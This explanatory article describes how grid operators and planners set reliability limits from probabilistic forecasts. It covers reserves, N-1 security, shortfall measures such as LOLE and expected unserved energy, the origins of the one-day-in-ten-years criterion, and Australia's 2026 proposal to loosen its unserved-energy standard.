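# How electricity grid operators turn probabilistic forecasts into enforceable reliability limits

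## How a power grid is kept in balance, and who is responsible

A grid operator is the body that keeps electricity supply and demand in balance, and power lines within their limits, across a region or country. Operators have to make decisions before they know tomorrow's demand, how hard the wind will blow or which power station will break down, so they work from forecasts. These forecasts are increasingly probabilistic, meaning that they give a range of outcomes and how likely each one is. The operator must turn that range into a definite figure, such as how many megawatts of spare generation to hold tomorrow evening. (A megawatt, or MW, is a million watts. A gas turbine may produce 75 MW and a large nuclear unit more than 1,000.) Some of the resulting limits are legal duties that a regulator can check against measurements, while others are planning targets that nobody enforces.

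### Frequency and reserves

The wires of a grid store practically no energy, so generators have to produce at each moment what customers are using. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a guide from the body that writes North America's reliability standards, compares a whole grid to a single large machine, with all the generators working together. The generators turn in step, and their common speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency drops. A surplus speeds them up. The frequency, which can be measured at any wall socket, therefore shows whether the system as a whole is short of power at that instant. It varies slightly all the time, but large drops are dangerous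 because protective equipment disconnects generators when the frequency falls too far or too fast, and each disconnection deepens the shortage.

To prevent this, operators keep generation, storage or flexible demand in reserve to cover forecast errors and breakdowns. In the first few seconds after a large generator fails, inertia slows the fall in frequency, because heavy rotating machines release stored energy as they slow down. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and do not inherently supply inertia, so the frequency can fall faster on a grid that relies on them. The quickest reserves respond automatically within seconds. Governors, which work much like a car's cruise control, sense the falling frequency and feed more energy to the turbines. NERC stresses that they stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to normal.

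Reserves that act over roughly one to ten minutes restore the grid's frequency to normal, as the operator's computers signal selected plants to raise their output. Over the following tens of minutes and hours, the operator brings on slower plants, which frees the fast reserves for the next failure. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's law on operating transmission grids, calls these successive layers frequency containment, frequency restoration and replacement reserves. Australia's operator buys its response to breakdowns in four speeds, from one second to five minutes. Sudden breakdowns mostly determine how much of the fastest reserve a grid needs. Forecast errors build up over minutes and hours, so they have more effect on how much of the slower reserves it needs.

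### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

When reserve runs out, demand has to fall to match supply. Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the system running. Relays can do it automatically when the frequency drops below a set value, or the operator can order it.

Texas came close to a statewide blackout early on 15 February 2021, when extreme cold knocked out power stations across the state, according to Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had already cut off 2,000 MW of demand when the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. It ordered another 3,000 MW cut, which helped for only seconds. At 1:55 a.m., with the frequency at 59.302 Hz and about four minutes and 37 seconds left before a blackout, ERCOT ordered a further cut of 3,500 MW. Two minutes later the frequency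 was back at about 59.7 Hz.

The load shedding that saved the Texas grid lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 MW at its peak, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, the federal energy regulator. More than 4.5 million people in the state lost power, some because the weather had brought down local lines. At least 210 people died during the event, most from causes connected to the outages. The load shedding also cut power to some gas facilities, which further reduced the fuel reaching power stations.

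Load shedding corrects only a shortage of power. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a collapse that began when voltage rose too high. This caused generators to disconnect one after another, which pushed the voltage even higher. Automatic load shedding worked in both countries but could not stop the blackout.

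### Line limits and the N-1 rule

Besides balancing supply and demand across the whole grid, operators must keep the flow on each line within safe limits. Current heats a line, and an overheated line sags towards the ground and may suffer damage, so each line has a thermal limit. Operators also have to respect limits on voltage and stability. Power divides among all the available routes according to their electrical properties. When one line goes out of service, its flow moves to neighbouring lines almost at once and may overload them. A series of such failures can black out a region even when it has plenty of generation.

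This is why operators sometimes shed load in one place while power is available in another. On the same February morning, MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, lost two lines to ice in eastern Texas, along with more than 1,400 MW of generation. It cut 800 MW of customer demand there in two steps. According to FERC and NERC, some of the overloads behind this decision already existed, while others would have appeared only if another piece of equipment had failed.

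Grid operators routinely act on failures that have not yet happened. Engineers call the sudden loss of a generator, line or other large element a contingency. The traditional rule, called N-1, is that the system must survive the loss of any one of its N elements. Suppose two identical lines connect a windy coast to a city, and each can carry 1,000 MW. Together they could carry 2,000 MW, but under N-1 the operator allows only 1,000 MW, because either line may have to take the whole flow. European law permits a brief overload after the failure if the operator has a remedy ready. EU operators must simulate every contingency on their list at least once every 15 minutes. The European Commission exempts them from N-1 while they are switching equipment or preparing a remedy. It also exempts them where the consequences would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise.

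Operators apply the same principle to generation by holding enough reserve to replace the largest single loss. Britain's standard requires the operator to secure the system against the largest loss of supply that a credible fault could cause. After such a fault, the frequency must stay at or above 49.5 Hz or return there within 60 seconds.

N-1 is deterministic. It needs a list of possible failures and no exact probabilities, and anyone with the same model of the grid can check it. Its weakness is the edge of the list. Everything on it gets full protection, however unlikely, and an event just outside it may get none. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator, documents what happened when several losses came together:

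| Time after the lightning strike | What happened | Total generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Small local generators, most of the Hornsea 1 wind farm and one unit at Little Barford power station stopped supplying | More than 1,130 MW |
| Seconds later | More small generators tripped because the frequency was falling fast | About 1,500 MW |
| 25 seconds | Reserve halted the fall at 49.1 Hz | About 1,500 MW |
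| About a minute or more | A second Little Barford unit shut down, and output fell further at 49 Hz | At least 1,990 MW |

The operator, then National Grid ESO, was holding reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW. When the frequency dropped below 48.8 Hz, relays cut off 1.15 million customers. National Grid ESO described this as turning off 5% of supply to protect the other 95%, while Ofgem put the cut at about 4% of national demand. The frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

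### Why operators turned to probabilities

Weather-driven supply and demand pose a different problem from a discrete event such as a lightning strike, because a forecast error has no natural maximum, whereas the loss of a power station is limited by its capacity. Wind output may be 50 MW below the forecast, or 500, or 3,000, and N-1 doesn't specify which shortfall to prepare for. Demand also depends on the weather, and rooftop solar output now shifts it further. *Reliability and Security Frameworks in the NEM* (2026), by AEMC, the commission that makes the rules for Australia's National Electricity Market, notes that shortages there used to occur on very hot or very cold days, when plant or a link between regions failed unexpectedly. As wind and solar take over, the commission expects cloudy, still days that coincide with plant outages to matter more.

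Operators still use N-1, but they also use probability to decide which contingencies it covers. European operators must consider how likely each contingency is when listing those to plan for. They must add an exceptional contingency, such as several failures with a common cause, when the weather makes it significantly more likely. Australia's operator does much the same during bushfires and lightning storms. In these cases, operators are still only deciding whether to include each contingency. To account for forecast errors, they need a full probability distribution, which requires two ideas from statistics.

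Suppose an operator forecasts 5,000 MW of wind power for 6 p.m. tomorrow. It calculates how far actual output fell short of the forecast in each of 1,000 comparable past hours. The shortfall was below 600 MW in 900 of those hours and below 1,100 MW in 990. A quantile is the value that a quantity stays below with a given probability, so the 90% quantile of the shortfall is 600 MW and the 99% quantile is 1,100 MW. If tomorrow resembles those past hours, there is about a 1% chance that wind output will be below 3,900 MW, but the quantile does not measure how far below.

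A forecast is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives a 1% chance that the shortfall in a given hour will exceed 1,100 MW, that should happen in about ten of the next 1,000 such hours. If it happens in 40, the forecast is badly calibrated, and the operator has been running four times the risk it thought it had chosen. A single shortfall above 1,100 MW is little evidence either way, since even with a well-calibrated forecast one should occur about once in every hundred hours.

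Real forecasts use the same idea under other names. Australia's operator publishes demand forecasts at 10%, 50% and 90% "probability of exceedance". Demand should exceed the 10% figure one time in ten, so that figure is the 90% quantile.

### Years ahead and hours ahead

Probabilities are used at two very different lead times. Planners use them to assess adequacy, which means whether a region will have enough plant, storage, flexible demand and transmission in the years to come. They simulate future years many times, average the shortfalls and compare the result with a planning standard, such as a maximum loss of load expectation (the expected number of hours or days a year in which supply falls short). Australia's standard is that expected unserved energy should not exceed 0.002% of a region's annual demand. AEMC says that nobody "enforces" this standard, which exists to inform investors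 and the operator. Shortfalls in a single year can be far worse than the standard without showing that the planners were wrong.

Operation covers the next few hours and relies on existing plant. Operators need enough reserve ready and lines that can carry the flows, and the limits apply to measured quantities, above all frequency. A region can have enough power stations and still fail in operation, or the reverse. Britain in 2019 and Spain in 2025 lost some or all of their supply without any general shortage of power stations. Texas ran severely short of working plant, but its operator kept the grid running by shedding load.

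### Who does what

Several bodies share responsibility for this. The operator runs the system, but usually a second body writes the standards and a third enforces them.

| Role | Britain (2019) | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | National Grid ESO | Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) | Regional operators such as ERCOT and MISO |
| Standard-setter | Industry panels; Ofgem approves changes | AEMC and its Reliability Panel | NERC; the federal regulator approves its standards |
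| Regulator | Ofgem | Australian Energy Regulator | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |

In Britain, generators on the transmission grid must stay connected and keep supplying power through a routine fault, and any that sell reserve must deliver it when the operator calls for it. Local network companies carry out most load shedding. Suppliers, the companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses, may have to contract for enough electricity in advance. In Australia, if the operator forecasts a material gap in supply three years and three months ahead, suppliers must sign contracts that cover their share of the peak demand expected one year in two.

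In the wind example, the operator uses the distribution of past forecast errors to decide how much reserve it needs. It first picks a confidence level, which is the probability that the reserve will be enough. A 99% level requires 1,100 MW, while a 90% level requires only 600 MW. The statistics don't determine which level to choose, so the operator has to weigh cost against risk. If it chooses 99%, it is then obliged to secure 1,100 MW for six o'clock, and the generators it pays must be ready. If they are not, someone may face a penalty.

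The last steps are much easier to enforce than the first. A regulator can check records to see whether 1,100 MW was available on a given evening, but needs hundreds of evenings to judge whether the risk really was 1%, and by then the mix of power plants may have changed.

After the British outage, the companies behind Hornsea 1 and Little Barford agreed to pay £4.5 million each into an industry redress fund. Two local network companies paid £1.5 million between them for reconnecting customers before the operator had told them to. Ofgem did not find that the operator had failed to meet its requirements in a way that contributed to the outage, although the reserve it held covered only about half of the generation lost.

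## Choosing a measure of shortfall and calculating it

Planners can describe power shortages by how often they happen, how long they last or how much demand goes unmet. A planning standard limits one or more of these, and the choice of which to limit affects which grids pass and which new plants look worth building.

### What each measure counts

The most widely used measure is the loss of load expectation, or LOLE. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2021), a short guide written for a working group of the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, defines LOLE as the expected number of "event-periods" in a stated span of time. An event-period is a day or an hour in which supply falls short of demand at some point. North American planners usually count days, and most allow 0.1 a year, which they call "one day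 in ten years". A day with a 15-minute shortfall counts the same as a day with no power at all. European planners usually count hours but still call the result LOLE, so Britain's limit of three a year is in hours, while the American limit of 0.1 is in days.

Loss-of-load frequency is the expected number of events, where an event is an unbroken run of hours with a shortfall. Two brief shortfalls on the same day count as two events but one shortfall day, while one that runs past midnight counts as one event and two shortfall days.

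Expected unserved energy is the expected amount of demand not met, in megawatt-hours (MWh, one megawatt for one hour). Planners often divide it by annual demand to compare grids of different sizes. Australia's limit of 0.002% is equivalent to about ten minutes without power per customer per year, averaged over the long term, according to AEMC.

The differences between these measures are easiest to see in real emergencies. Stenclik (2024), in *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit organisation of grid specialists, compared three from the United States:

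| | California, August 2020 | Texas, February 2021 | Southeast, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a shortfall | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Separate events | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hours of shortfall | 6 | 71 | 7 |
| Unserved energy (MWh) | 2,700 | 990,000 | 40,000 |
| Largest shortfall (MW) | 1,072 | More than 20,000 | 5,400 |

The Texas emergency was twice as bad as California's measured in days, more than 360 times as bad measured in unserved energy, and half as bad measured by number of events. Counting hours captures the length of the Texas emergency but not the depth of the Southeast's, which lasted about as long as California's but left roughly 15 times as much demand unmet.

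Unserved energy reflects the depth and duration of shortfalls but not how often customers lose power. An average of 300 MWh a year could mean 300 MWh every year or 3,000 MWh once a decade. None of these averages shows whether shortfalls are clustered. Ten shortfall days spread evenly over a century and ten in a single winter of that century both average 0.1 days a year.

### A worked example

Suppose a town's demand peaks at 200 MW every day. Its power stations are identical 100 MW units, and each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the town has three units, it runs short when two or more are out at the peak. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two are out is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.007125. The chance that all three are out is 0.05³, or 0.000125. The total is 0.00725, and multiplying by 365 gives about 2.65 shortfall days a year.

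To find the expected unserved energy, the planner weights each possible shortfall by its probability. If the peak lasts one hour, three units give (100 MW × 0.007125 + 200 MW × 0.000125) × 365, or about 269 MWh a year. The same method gives the results for four and five units:

| Units | Town runs short if | Chance on a given day | LOLE (days a year) | Expected unserved energy (MWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
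| 3 | 2 or more are out | 0.725% | 2.65 | 269 |
| 4 | 3 or more are out | 0.048% | 0.18 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 or more are out | 0.003% | 0.01 | 1 |

The town's LOLE falls below 0.1 days a year only with the fifth unit. If the peak lasted four hours and the same units stayed out the whole time, the LOLE in days would not change, but the hours of shortfall and the unserved energy would both be four times as high.

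Five units provide 500 MW of capacity for 200 MW of demand, far more than a real grid would carry. The town needs this much because each failure removes a large share of its supply. If the units were 10 MW each and failed just as often, 26 of them (260 MW) would bring the LOLE down to 0.08 days a year. Both results depend on the units failing independently, and a cold spell that stopped several at once would make shortfalls much more likely.

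### Simulating many possible years

Early adequacy studies, like this example, compared each day's highest demand with the available generating capacity. That no longer works well, because solar output can move the riskiest hours away from the peak, and a battery can help at 8 p.m. only if it still has charge after supplying power at 5 p.m. Many planners therefore simulate every hour of the period in sequence. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Resource Adequacy Background*, the documentation for an American adequacy model, describes both approaches.

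The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. The planner takes the weather from a past year and works out the hourly demand, wind output and solar output it would produce on the future grid. A computer draws random breakdowns for the power stations and steps through the 8,760 hours of the year. In each hour it runs the available plant, charges or discharges storage, brings in any imports and records the demand left unmet. The planner repeats this with different breakdowns and weather, then averages the results.

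ENTSO-E's *European Resource Adequacy Assessment* (2025) uses such averages for both LOLE and expected unserved energy. For an area with several zones, it counts an hour as a shortfall if any zone is short. If two zones each run short for two hours at different times, the combined area has four hours of shortfall, so planners cannot compare the LOLE of a large area directly with that of a small one.

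Most simulated years contain no shortfall, so the average takes many samples to settle. In slides that share the IEEE guide's title, Tindemans, Stephen and Figueroa Acevedo (2021) plotted an estimate that reached 0.1004 days a year, plus or minus 4.3%, after 5,000 samples. That is about the precision one would expect, because 5,000 years at 0.1 days each contain only about 500 shortfall days, and a random count of 500 typically varies by about 22, or 4.5%.

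More computing reduces this error, but it cannot make up for weather missing from the records. Australia's operator, AEMO, combines 13 past weather years with around 100 random patterns of breakdowns, according to AEMC's *Review of the form of the reliability standard and administered price cap* (2024). Thirteen years may contain few of the rare conditions that matter most. Stenclik reports a study of a future Texas grid with more renewables, in which nearly half of all shortfall events came from three days in a 40-year weather record. The five riskiest days were all in the 1980s, so a study that used only weather since 1990 would have missed them all.

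### Measuring the worst years

Simulation also gives planners the full spread of outcomes, from which they can calculate tail measures such as value at risk, which is a quantile. To calculate it for duration, a planner records the longest shortfall in each simulated year, using zero for years without one, and finds the length that only, say, one year in 40 exceeds (the 97.5th percentile). *Metrics Explainers*, a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives an example from Belgium, whose operator has used a limit of 20 shortfall hours at the 95th percentile alongside a limit of three hours on the average.

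Value at risk leaves out how bad the worst years are. Suppose the longest shortfall is eight hours or less in 975 of 1,000 simulated years. In the other 25 it might be nine hours or 90, and the value at risk would be eight hours either way. Conditional value at risk is the average over those 25 years, so it would show the difference. However, it depends heavily on a handful of results, which may all come from the same few days of weather.

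Because the probabilities of such events are uncertain, some planners also test their plans against specific emergencies without assigning the emergencies a probability. Tri-State, an electricity supplier in Colorado, checks its plans against extreme weather events. A plan fails if it leaves more than three hours of shortfall in any one event, or more than 20% of demand unmet in any hour.

The length and depth of a shortfall also depend on when batteries discharge. Stenclik compares simulations of the Texas grid that differ only in how the model schedules its batteries. When the batteries discharged as soon as a shortfall began, the LOLE was 0.08 days a year and the deepest shortfall was 9,000 MW. When the model spread their output to keep shortfalls shallow, the LOLE rose to 0.11 days a year and the deepest shortfall fell to 4,300 MW. Expected unserved energy was 725 MWh a year in both cases.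 Under a limit of 0.1 days a year, the same grid would therefore pass with the first schedule and fail with the second.

### Why one day in ten years is not 2.4 hours a year

A tenth of a day is 2.4 hours, so planners often convert the American standard into an hourly one by allowing 2.4 hours of shortfall a year. Stephen and colleagues explain that this is a mistake, because the original standard limits the number of days with a shortfall, not the total hours of shortfall. Tindemans, Stephen and Figueroa Acevedo give the analogy of a desert town where it has rained on ten days in a century. On average, that is one day with rain every ten years, but it may have rained for only an hour each time, rather than 24.

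A standard of 24 shortfall hours per decade permits a less reliable grid than a standard of one shortfall day per decade, where both are averages. The daily standard counts a day once whether its shortfall lasts one hour or 24. A grid that meets the hourly standard could therefore have one-hour shortfalls on 24 different days. The two standards are equally strict only if every shortfall lasts a full day.

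A simulation for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, gives an idea of the size of the error. Stenclik reports that it produced 0.1 shortfall days and 0.3 shortfall hours a year, an average of three hours per shortfall day. At that average, a limit of 2.4 hours would allow 0.8 shortfall days a year, or eight in ten years instead of one. The average differs from grid to grid, so no exact conversion exists. Stephen and colleagues object only to treating a 2.4-hour target as equivalent to the older standard, not to the target itself.

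EPRI ranks "one event in ten years" as the strictest of the three versions, followed by one day and then 24 hours. That order holds when a day may contain several shortfalls, but it reverses for events that last several days. The Texas emergency would count as one event or as four days, depending on the version.

The conversion remains in use despite these corrections. WECC's *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022), a note from the organisation that oversees grid reliability in the western United States, equates one day in ten years with 24 hours in ten years, and then with 2.4 hours a year. It also sets a threshold for each hour, but gives two versions that differ by a factor of ten. One requires enough supply 99.8% of the time, and the other allows a 0.02% chance of shortfall. The 99.8% is probably a slip for 99.98%, since 2.4 hours is about 0.027% of a year.

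The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) makes the same conversion. It calls the one-day-in-ten-years criterion "antiquated" and says planners do not calculate it uniformly. It then adopts a limit of 2.4 hours a year, which it says "translates into" one day in ten years. The two are not equivalent because, as a footnote explains, the 2.4 hours are the sum of separate periods. The report also limits unserved energy to 0.002% of demand, which guards against deep shortfalls but still allows many brief, shallow ones.

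### Several measures or one

Relying on a single measure was less of a problem when most shortfalls were alike. If they all last a few hours and reach a similar depth, the number of days with a shortfall is a fair guide to the energy not supplied. Batteries weaken this relationship because they can prevent many short shortfalls but run out during long ones. The remaining shortfalls are fewer, longer and deeper.

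The choice of measure can also change which season looks most dangerous. In the PJM simulation, summer had 67% of the shortfall days and winter had 68% of the unserved energy, while the shortfall hours were split evenly between the two seasons. A planner using LOLE in days would favour plants that help on summer evenings, whereas one using unserved energy would prepare for long cold spells.

Stenclik therefore recommends using at least LOLE, expected unserved energy and an indicator of tail risk. EPRI also advises planners to use several measures. In an informal ESIG poll of more than 175 people, 75% preferred this approach, although most respondents came from ESIG's own webinar and task force. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics, consultants to the British government, have warned that a limit of three hours a year may not reflect the risks of a grid without fossil fuels.

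The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Council sets resource adequacy thresholds for Ninth Power Plan* (2025) describes a standard that limits four measures of shortfall, and a plan must meet all four limits. The expected number of shortfall events may not exceed 0.1 in summer, 0.1 in winter or 0.2 over the year. In 39 years out of 40, no shortfall may last longer than eight hours or exceed 1,200 MW, and the year's total may not exceed 9,600 MWh. A shortfall here means that emergency measures are used, not necessarily that customers lose power. The council previously considered only the probability of having any shortfall in a year.

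Using several measures has drawbacks, as Stenclik acknowledges. The standard becomes harder to explain and harder to convert into an amount of capacity to buy. And if one limit is always the strictest, the others make no difference.

Australia's Reliability Panel, a body within AEMC, considered the alternatives in 2024 and kept expected unserved energy as its only measure. Australia uses the standard to set a cap on wholesale electricity prices, which affects how much plant investors build. A single number is easier to translate into a price than several limits, any of which might be the binding one. The panel also argued that separate limits rule out reasonable trade-offs. Customers might accept longer shortfalls if they became much rarer, but a fixed limit on duration would not allow this. The panel rejected a version based on conditional value at risk because it was less stable, was hard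 to explain and would have needed new data on what customers want.

Its simulations also suggested that extreme shortfalls would be rarer and milder than some had feared. The longest lasted 14 hours in one model and 21 in another. Fewer than 2% of events would have forced the operator to cut off the same customers more than once. The panel concluded that building plant for events expected once a century or less often would cost too much, whichever measure it used.

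AEMO was the only one of 12 respondents to oppose the decision. It accepted the simulation results but wanted a standard expressed as frequency, depth and duration, which it thought the public and governments would find easier to understand. It also expected outcomes in individual years to move further from the average as wind and solar grew. The panel replied that AEMO could keep publishing the frequency, depth and duration of shortfalls without making them part of the standard.

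The panel's case is convincing for a standard that feeds into a price cap, but weaker for the Pacific Northwest, where planners use the measures to judge whether a proposed mix of resources is good enough. The panel's reassurance about extreme events is also weaker than its argument about prices. The panel used 94 weather years, many more than AEMO's 13, and resampled the results to create 100,000 artificial years. But resampling cannot add weather that those 94 years did not contain, and the panel described 94 as relatively few from which to estimate probabilities.

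## Deciding how much risk to accept

Most North American planners accept a shortfall of one day in ten years, a level they inherited from engineers of the 1960s. Britain, the European Union and Australia set their levels by comparing the cost of new power stations with the cost of outages. The inherited level can be several times stricter than one calculated this way.

### Where one day in ten years came from

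In 1947, Calabrese published one of the first papers on the measure now called LOLE. It showed how to calculate the expected number of days on which peak demand would exceed available capacity. The industry took about two decades to agree on how many such days to tolerate. A 2015 history by Billinton and Chu, cited by Stephen and colleagues, traces those discussions up to the 1960s, when opinion converged on 0.1 days a year. Earlier engineers had argued that each operator should weigh the costs and benefits of avoiding shortfalls and choose a level that suited its own tolerance for risk. Later planners tended to adopt 0.1 without much justification.

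Stephen and colleagues call the criterion "arbitrary" and say the right level may vary from one system to another. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (2023), a group of large electricity users, made the same complaint to the state's utility commission. It pointed out that the commission's own staff looked into the matter in 2014 and found little or no reasoning behind the commission's traditional use of the criterion. The group suspects that regulated utilities favoured a strict criterion because it justified building more power plants, on which they earned a return. This is conjecture from customers who would have to pay for the extra plants.

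A standard with an arbitrary origin may still be sensible. Planners in different regions can compare their results against a shared convention, and a familiar number is harder to weaken quietly when money is short. But the convention includes no estimate of what reliability is worth, so planners can't use it to tell whether 0.1 days is too strict or too lax.

### Weighing new plant against outages

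The cost-benefit approach starts from the value of lost load, the estimated cost to customers of one unit of energy not supplied. Suppose that one more megawatt of generating capacity costs *C* a year to build and maintain, and that the value of lost load is *V* per MWh. The extra megawatt prevents outages only in hours of shortfall, when it supplies one more MWh per hour, worth *V* to the customers who would otherwise have lost it. If planners expect *H* hours of shortfall a year, the extra megawatt saves customers *V* × *H* a year.

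It is worth building as long as *V* × *H* is greater than *C*. Each addition reduces the hours of shortfall, so the next one saves less. Building should stop when the saving equals the cost:

*H* = *C* ÷ *V*

Minimising the total cost, *C* × *K* + *V* × *U*, gives the same result, where *K* is the capacity in megawatts and *U* is the expected unserved energy. Adding a megawatt reduces *U* by one MWh for every hour of shortfall, or *H* MWh in total, so the total cost is lowest where *C* equals *V* × *H*.

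Great Britain's standard of three hours a year comes from this formula. In 2013 the government's energy department put the cost of a new gas turbine at about £47,000 per MW per year and the value of lost load at about £17,000 per MWh. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.8 hours, which the government rounded to three.

The formula assumes the new turbine is always available. If the turbine worked only 90% of the time, each reliable megawatt would cost about £52,000 and the answer would rise to 3.1 hours. The formula also leaves out fuel, which matters little because the turbine would rarely run. Batteries are harder to include because one that runs out halfway through a shortfall saves customers less than *V* × *H*. They also earn money at other times, which planners would have to subtract from *C*.

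### How far apart the two approaches are

The town in the previous section, with its 200 MW daily peak and 100 MW units, shows how much the choice of approach can matter. If the peak lasts one hour and the British figures apply, each unit costs £4.7 million a year:

| Unit added | Unserved energy avoided (MWh a year) | Value to customers (a year) | Shortfall hours remaining (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
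| Third | 3,381 | £57.5 million | 2.65 |
| Fourth | 251 | £4.3 million | 0.18 |
| Fifth | 17 | £0.3 million | 0.01 |

The third unit is clearly worth its cost, but the fourth costs slightly more than it saves, so a planner using the cost-benefit rule would stop at three. A planner following the one-day-in-ten-years standard would have to build all five, paying about £280,000 for each MWh of shortfall the fifth unit prevented.

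The formula can also be solved for the value of lost load that a standard implies. The simulation of the PJM grid described earlier had 0.1 shortfall days and 0.3 shortfall hours a year. At the British cost of new plant, 0.3 hours is the efficient level only if lost load is worth about £157,000 per MWh, roughly nine times the British estimate. American plant costs differ from British ones, but probably not by enough to close that gap. The mistaken conversion of the American standard to 2.4 hours a year implies about £20,000 per MWh, which is much closer to the British estimate.

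### The European rule

Article 25 of Regulation (EU) 2019/943, the EU's electricity market law, requires a reliability standard in any member state that runs a capacity mechanism, a scheme that pays plants for being available. The national regulator proposes the standard, and the government or a body it designates sets it. The calculation must use at least the value of lost load and the cost of new entry, which is the *C* of the formula, and the state must express the result as both expected unserved energy and LOLE.

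ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, set the method in 2020. It divides the fixed cost of new plant by the difference between the value of lost load and the plant's running cost. Stephen and colleagues note that the result is in hours per year. The unit must be hours because the argument depends on how long an extra megawatt would be in use during shortfalls, which a count of days doesn't show.

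Each state estimates its own inputs to the procedure, so two neighbours can follow the same method and reach different standards. Governments care about the result because a stricter standard means buying more capacity, which customers pay for.

### Australia's proposal to accept more shortfall

In April 2026, the AEMC Reliability Panel's *2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* recommended relaxing Australia's limit on expected unserved energy from 0.002% to 0.003% of annual demand between July 2028 and June 2032. Averaged over all customers, the limit would rise from about 10 minutes without power a year to about 16. The panel also described this as an increase from roughly three to five hours of rotating power cuts for about half the population, once in ten years.

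Two of the panel's eleven members are AEMC commissioners. The other nine represent the grid operator AEMO, generators, large renewable generators, transmission companies, local networks, retailers, large energy users, ordinary customers, and owners of small-scale resources such as rooftop solar.

Both inputs to the cost-benefit calculation had changed in ways that favoured a looser standard. Australia's version of the value of lost load, the "value of customer reliability", comes from a survey the Australian Energy Regulator runs every five years. According to the AEMC, this value had fallen by an average of 18%. Under the simple formula, that fall alone would raise the efficient number of shortfall hours by about 22%. Gas turbines, still the cheapest way to cover the last rare shortages, had also become more expensive.

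In the panel's modelling, the total cost to customers was almost flat between 0.002% and 0.0035%, because cheaper supply roughly offset the cost of extra outages. The modelling therefore did not single out 0.003%. The AEMC Reliability Panel's *2026 RSSR Draft Report* (2025) had given a range of 0.002% to 0.004% and favoured the midpoint, 0.003%, as the level most compatible with stable price limits. The panel's *Rule Change Request to amend the reliability standard* (2026) puts the lowest total cost at around 0.0035%. The panel deliberately stopped short of that level because its inputs were uncertain and investors wanted gradual change.

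The cap on wholesale prices is the reason to change the standard even though the curve is so flat. Australia relies largely on wholesale prices to attract investment in power plants, and a gas turbine held for emergencies earns most of its income in a few very expensive hours. During load shedding the price rises to the cap, which is due to reach A$22,800 per MWh in July 2027 (in 2022 dollars). The planner's formula therefore also applies to an investor, with the price cap in place of the value of lost load. When turbines cost more and the cap stays the same, a turbine needs more hours of shortage to recover its cost.

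Meeting the 0.002% standard in every region would have required a higher cap, possibly higher than customers think reliability is worth. Keeping both the standard and the cap would have left a target that the market did not pay anyone to meet. The panel chose to keep the cap and loosen the standard. Its members all agreed that the least-cost standard was looser than the existing one.

### The arguments over the Australian change

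Consumer groups wanted the panel to go further. The Justice and Equity Centre (JEC), which speaks for household consumers, argued in its *Submission to AEMC 2026 Reliability Standard and Settings Review* (2025) that avoiding outages had cost consumers far more in recent years than the outages themselves. That comparison is weak evidence of overspending, because outages may have cost little as a result of the spending. The better test is whether the last megawatt of capacity was worth its price. By that test, the JEC, the large users' association EUAA and the retailer Shell Energy all put the cheapest level of unserved energy at 0.004% to 0.0045%.

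The JEC repeated its call for a looser standard in its *Submission in response to the AEMC Reliability Panel's 2026 Reliability Standard* (2026). According to the panel, consumer representatives feared that too much concern for regulatory stability would stop the standard from following the evidence. The panel agreed that stability should not override everything else, but said that even small changes to the standard affect decisions to build or close plants.

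Energy Consumers Australia's *Submission to the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) and the Reliability Panel* (2026) objected instead to the price limits, which it called much higher than reliability requires. It wanted the panel to take proper account of the capacity that governments now procure. The panel had left government support out of its main calculation so that the market could meet the standard without it, and noted that some schemes end in 2030. This gives customers some assurance, but if the schemes continue, customers may be paying for more investment incentive than they need.

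AEMO and several generating companies, including Snowy Hydro and CS Energy, wanted to keep 0.002%. They argued that investors need stable rules and that the data were too volatile to justify a change. Other companies, including Origin Energy and EnergyAustralia, supported 0.003%.

Customers may never notice the difference between the two standards. Shortages of generation caused only 0.1% of the energy lost in interruptions between mid-2010 and mid-2024, while faults on local networks caused more than 96%. The panel also found no breach of the existing standard in 2024–25, according to Allens' *National Electricity and Gas Rules Update May 2026* (2026), a law firm's digest. But a good recent record is not enough to decide between the standards, because shortages are rare under either one and coal plants are closing.

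The standard affects planning more immediately. AEMO compares its forecasts with the standard and uses it when deciding how much emergency reserve to buy, and network companies use it when assessing new transmission lines. A looser standard means fewer forecast gaps and less intervention for the same grid.

The change would be much larger than it appears for deciding when a forecast gap can oblige suppliers to sign contracts for electricity in advance. That decision now uses a temporary limit endorsed by ministers in 2020, which AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026) gives as 0.0006%. The temporary limit expires for this purpose on 30 June 2028, and the ordinary standard replaces it the next day. If that standard is 0.003%, the trigger will become five times looser.

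The panel can only make recommendations to the AEMC, which makes the decision. The panel asked for a fast-track process because it had already consulted the public twice. The AEMC recorded the request as pending and had not begun to consider it. Allens' *National Electricity and Gas Rules Update July 2026* (2026), which lists the rule changes under consideration on 1 August, includes the panel's companion request on minimum prices but not the one on the reliability standard. AEMO's August outlook still used the 0.002% standard.

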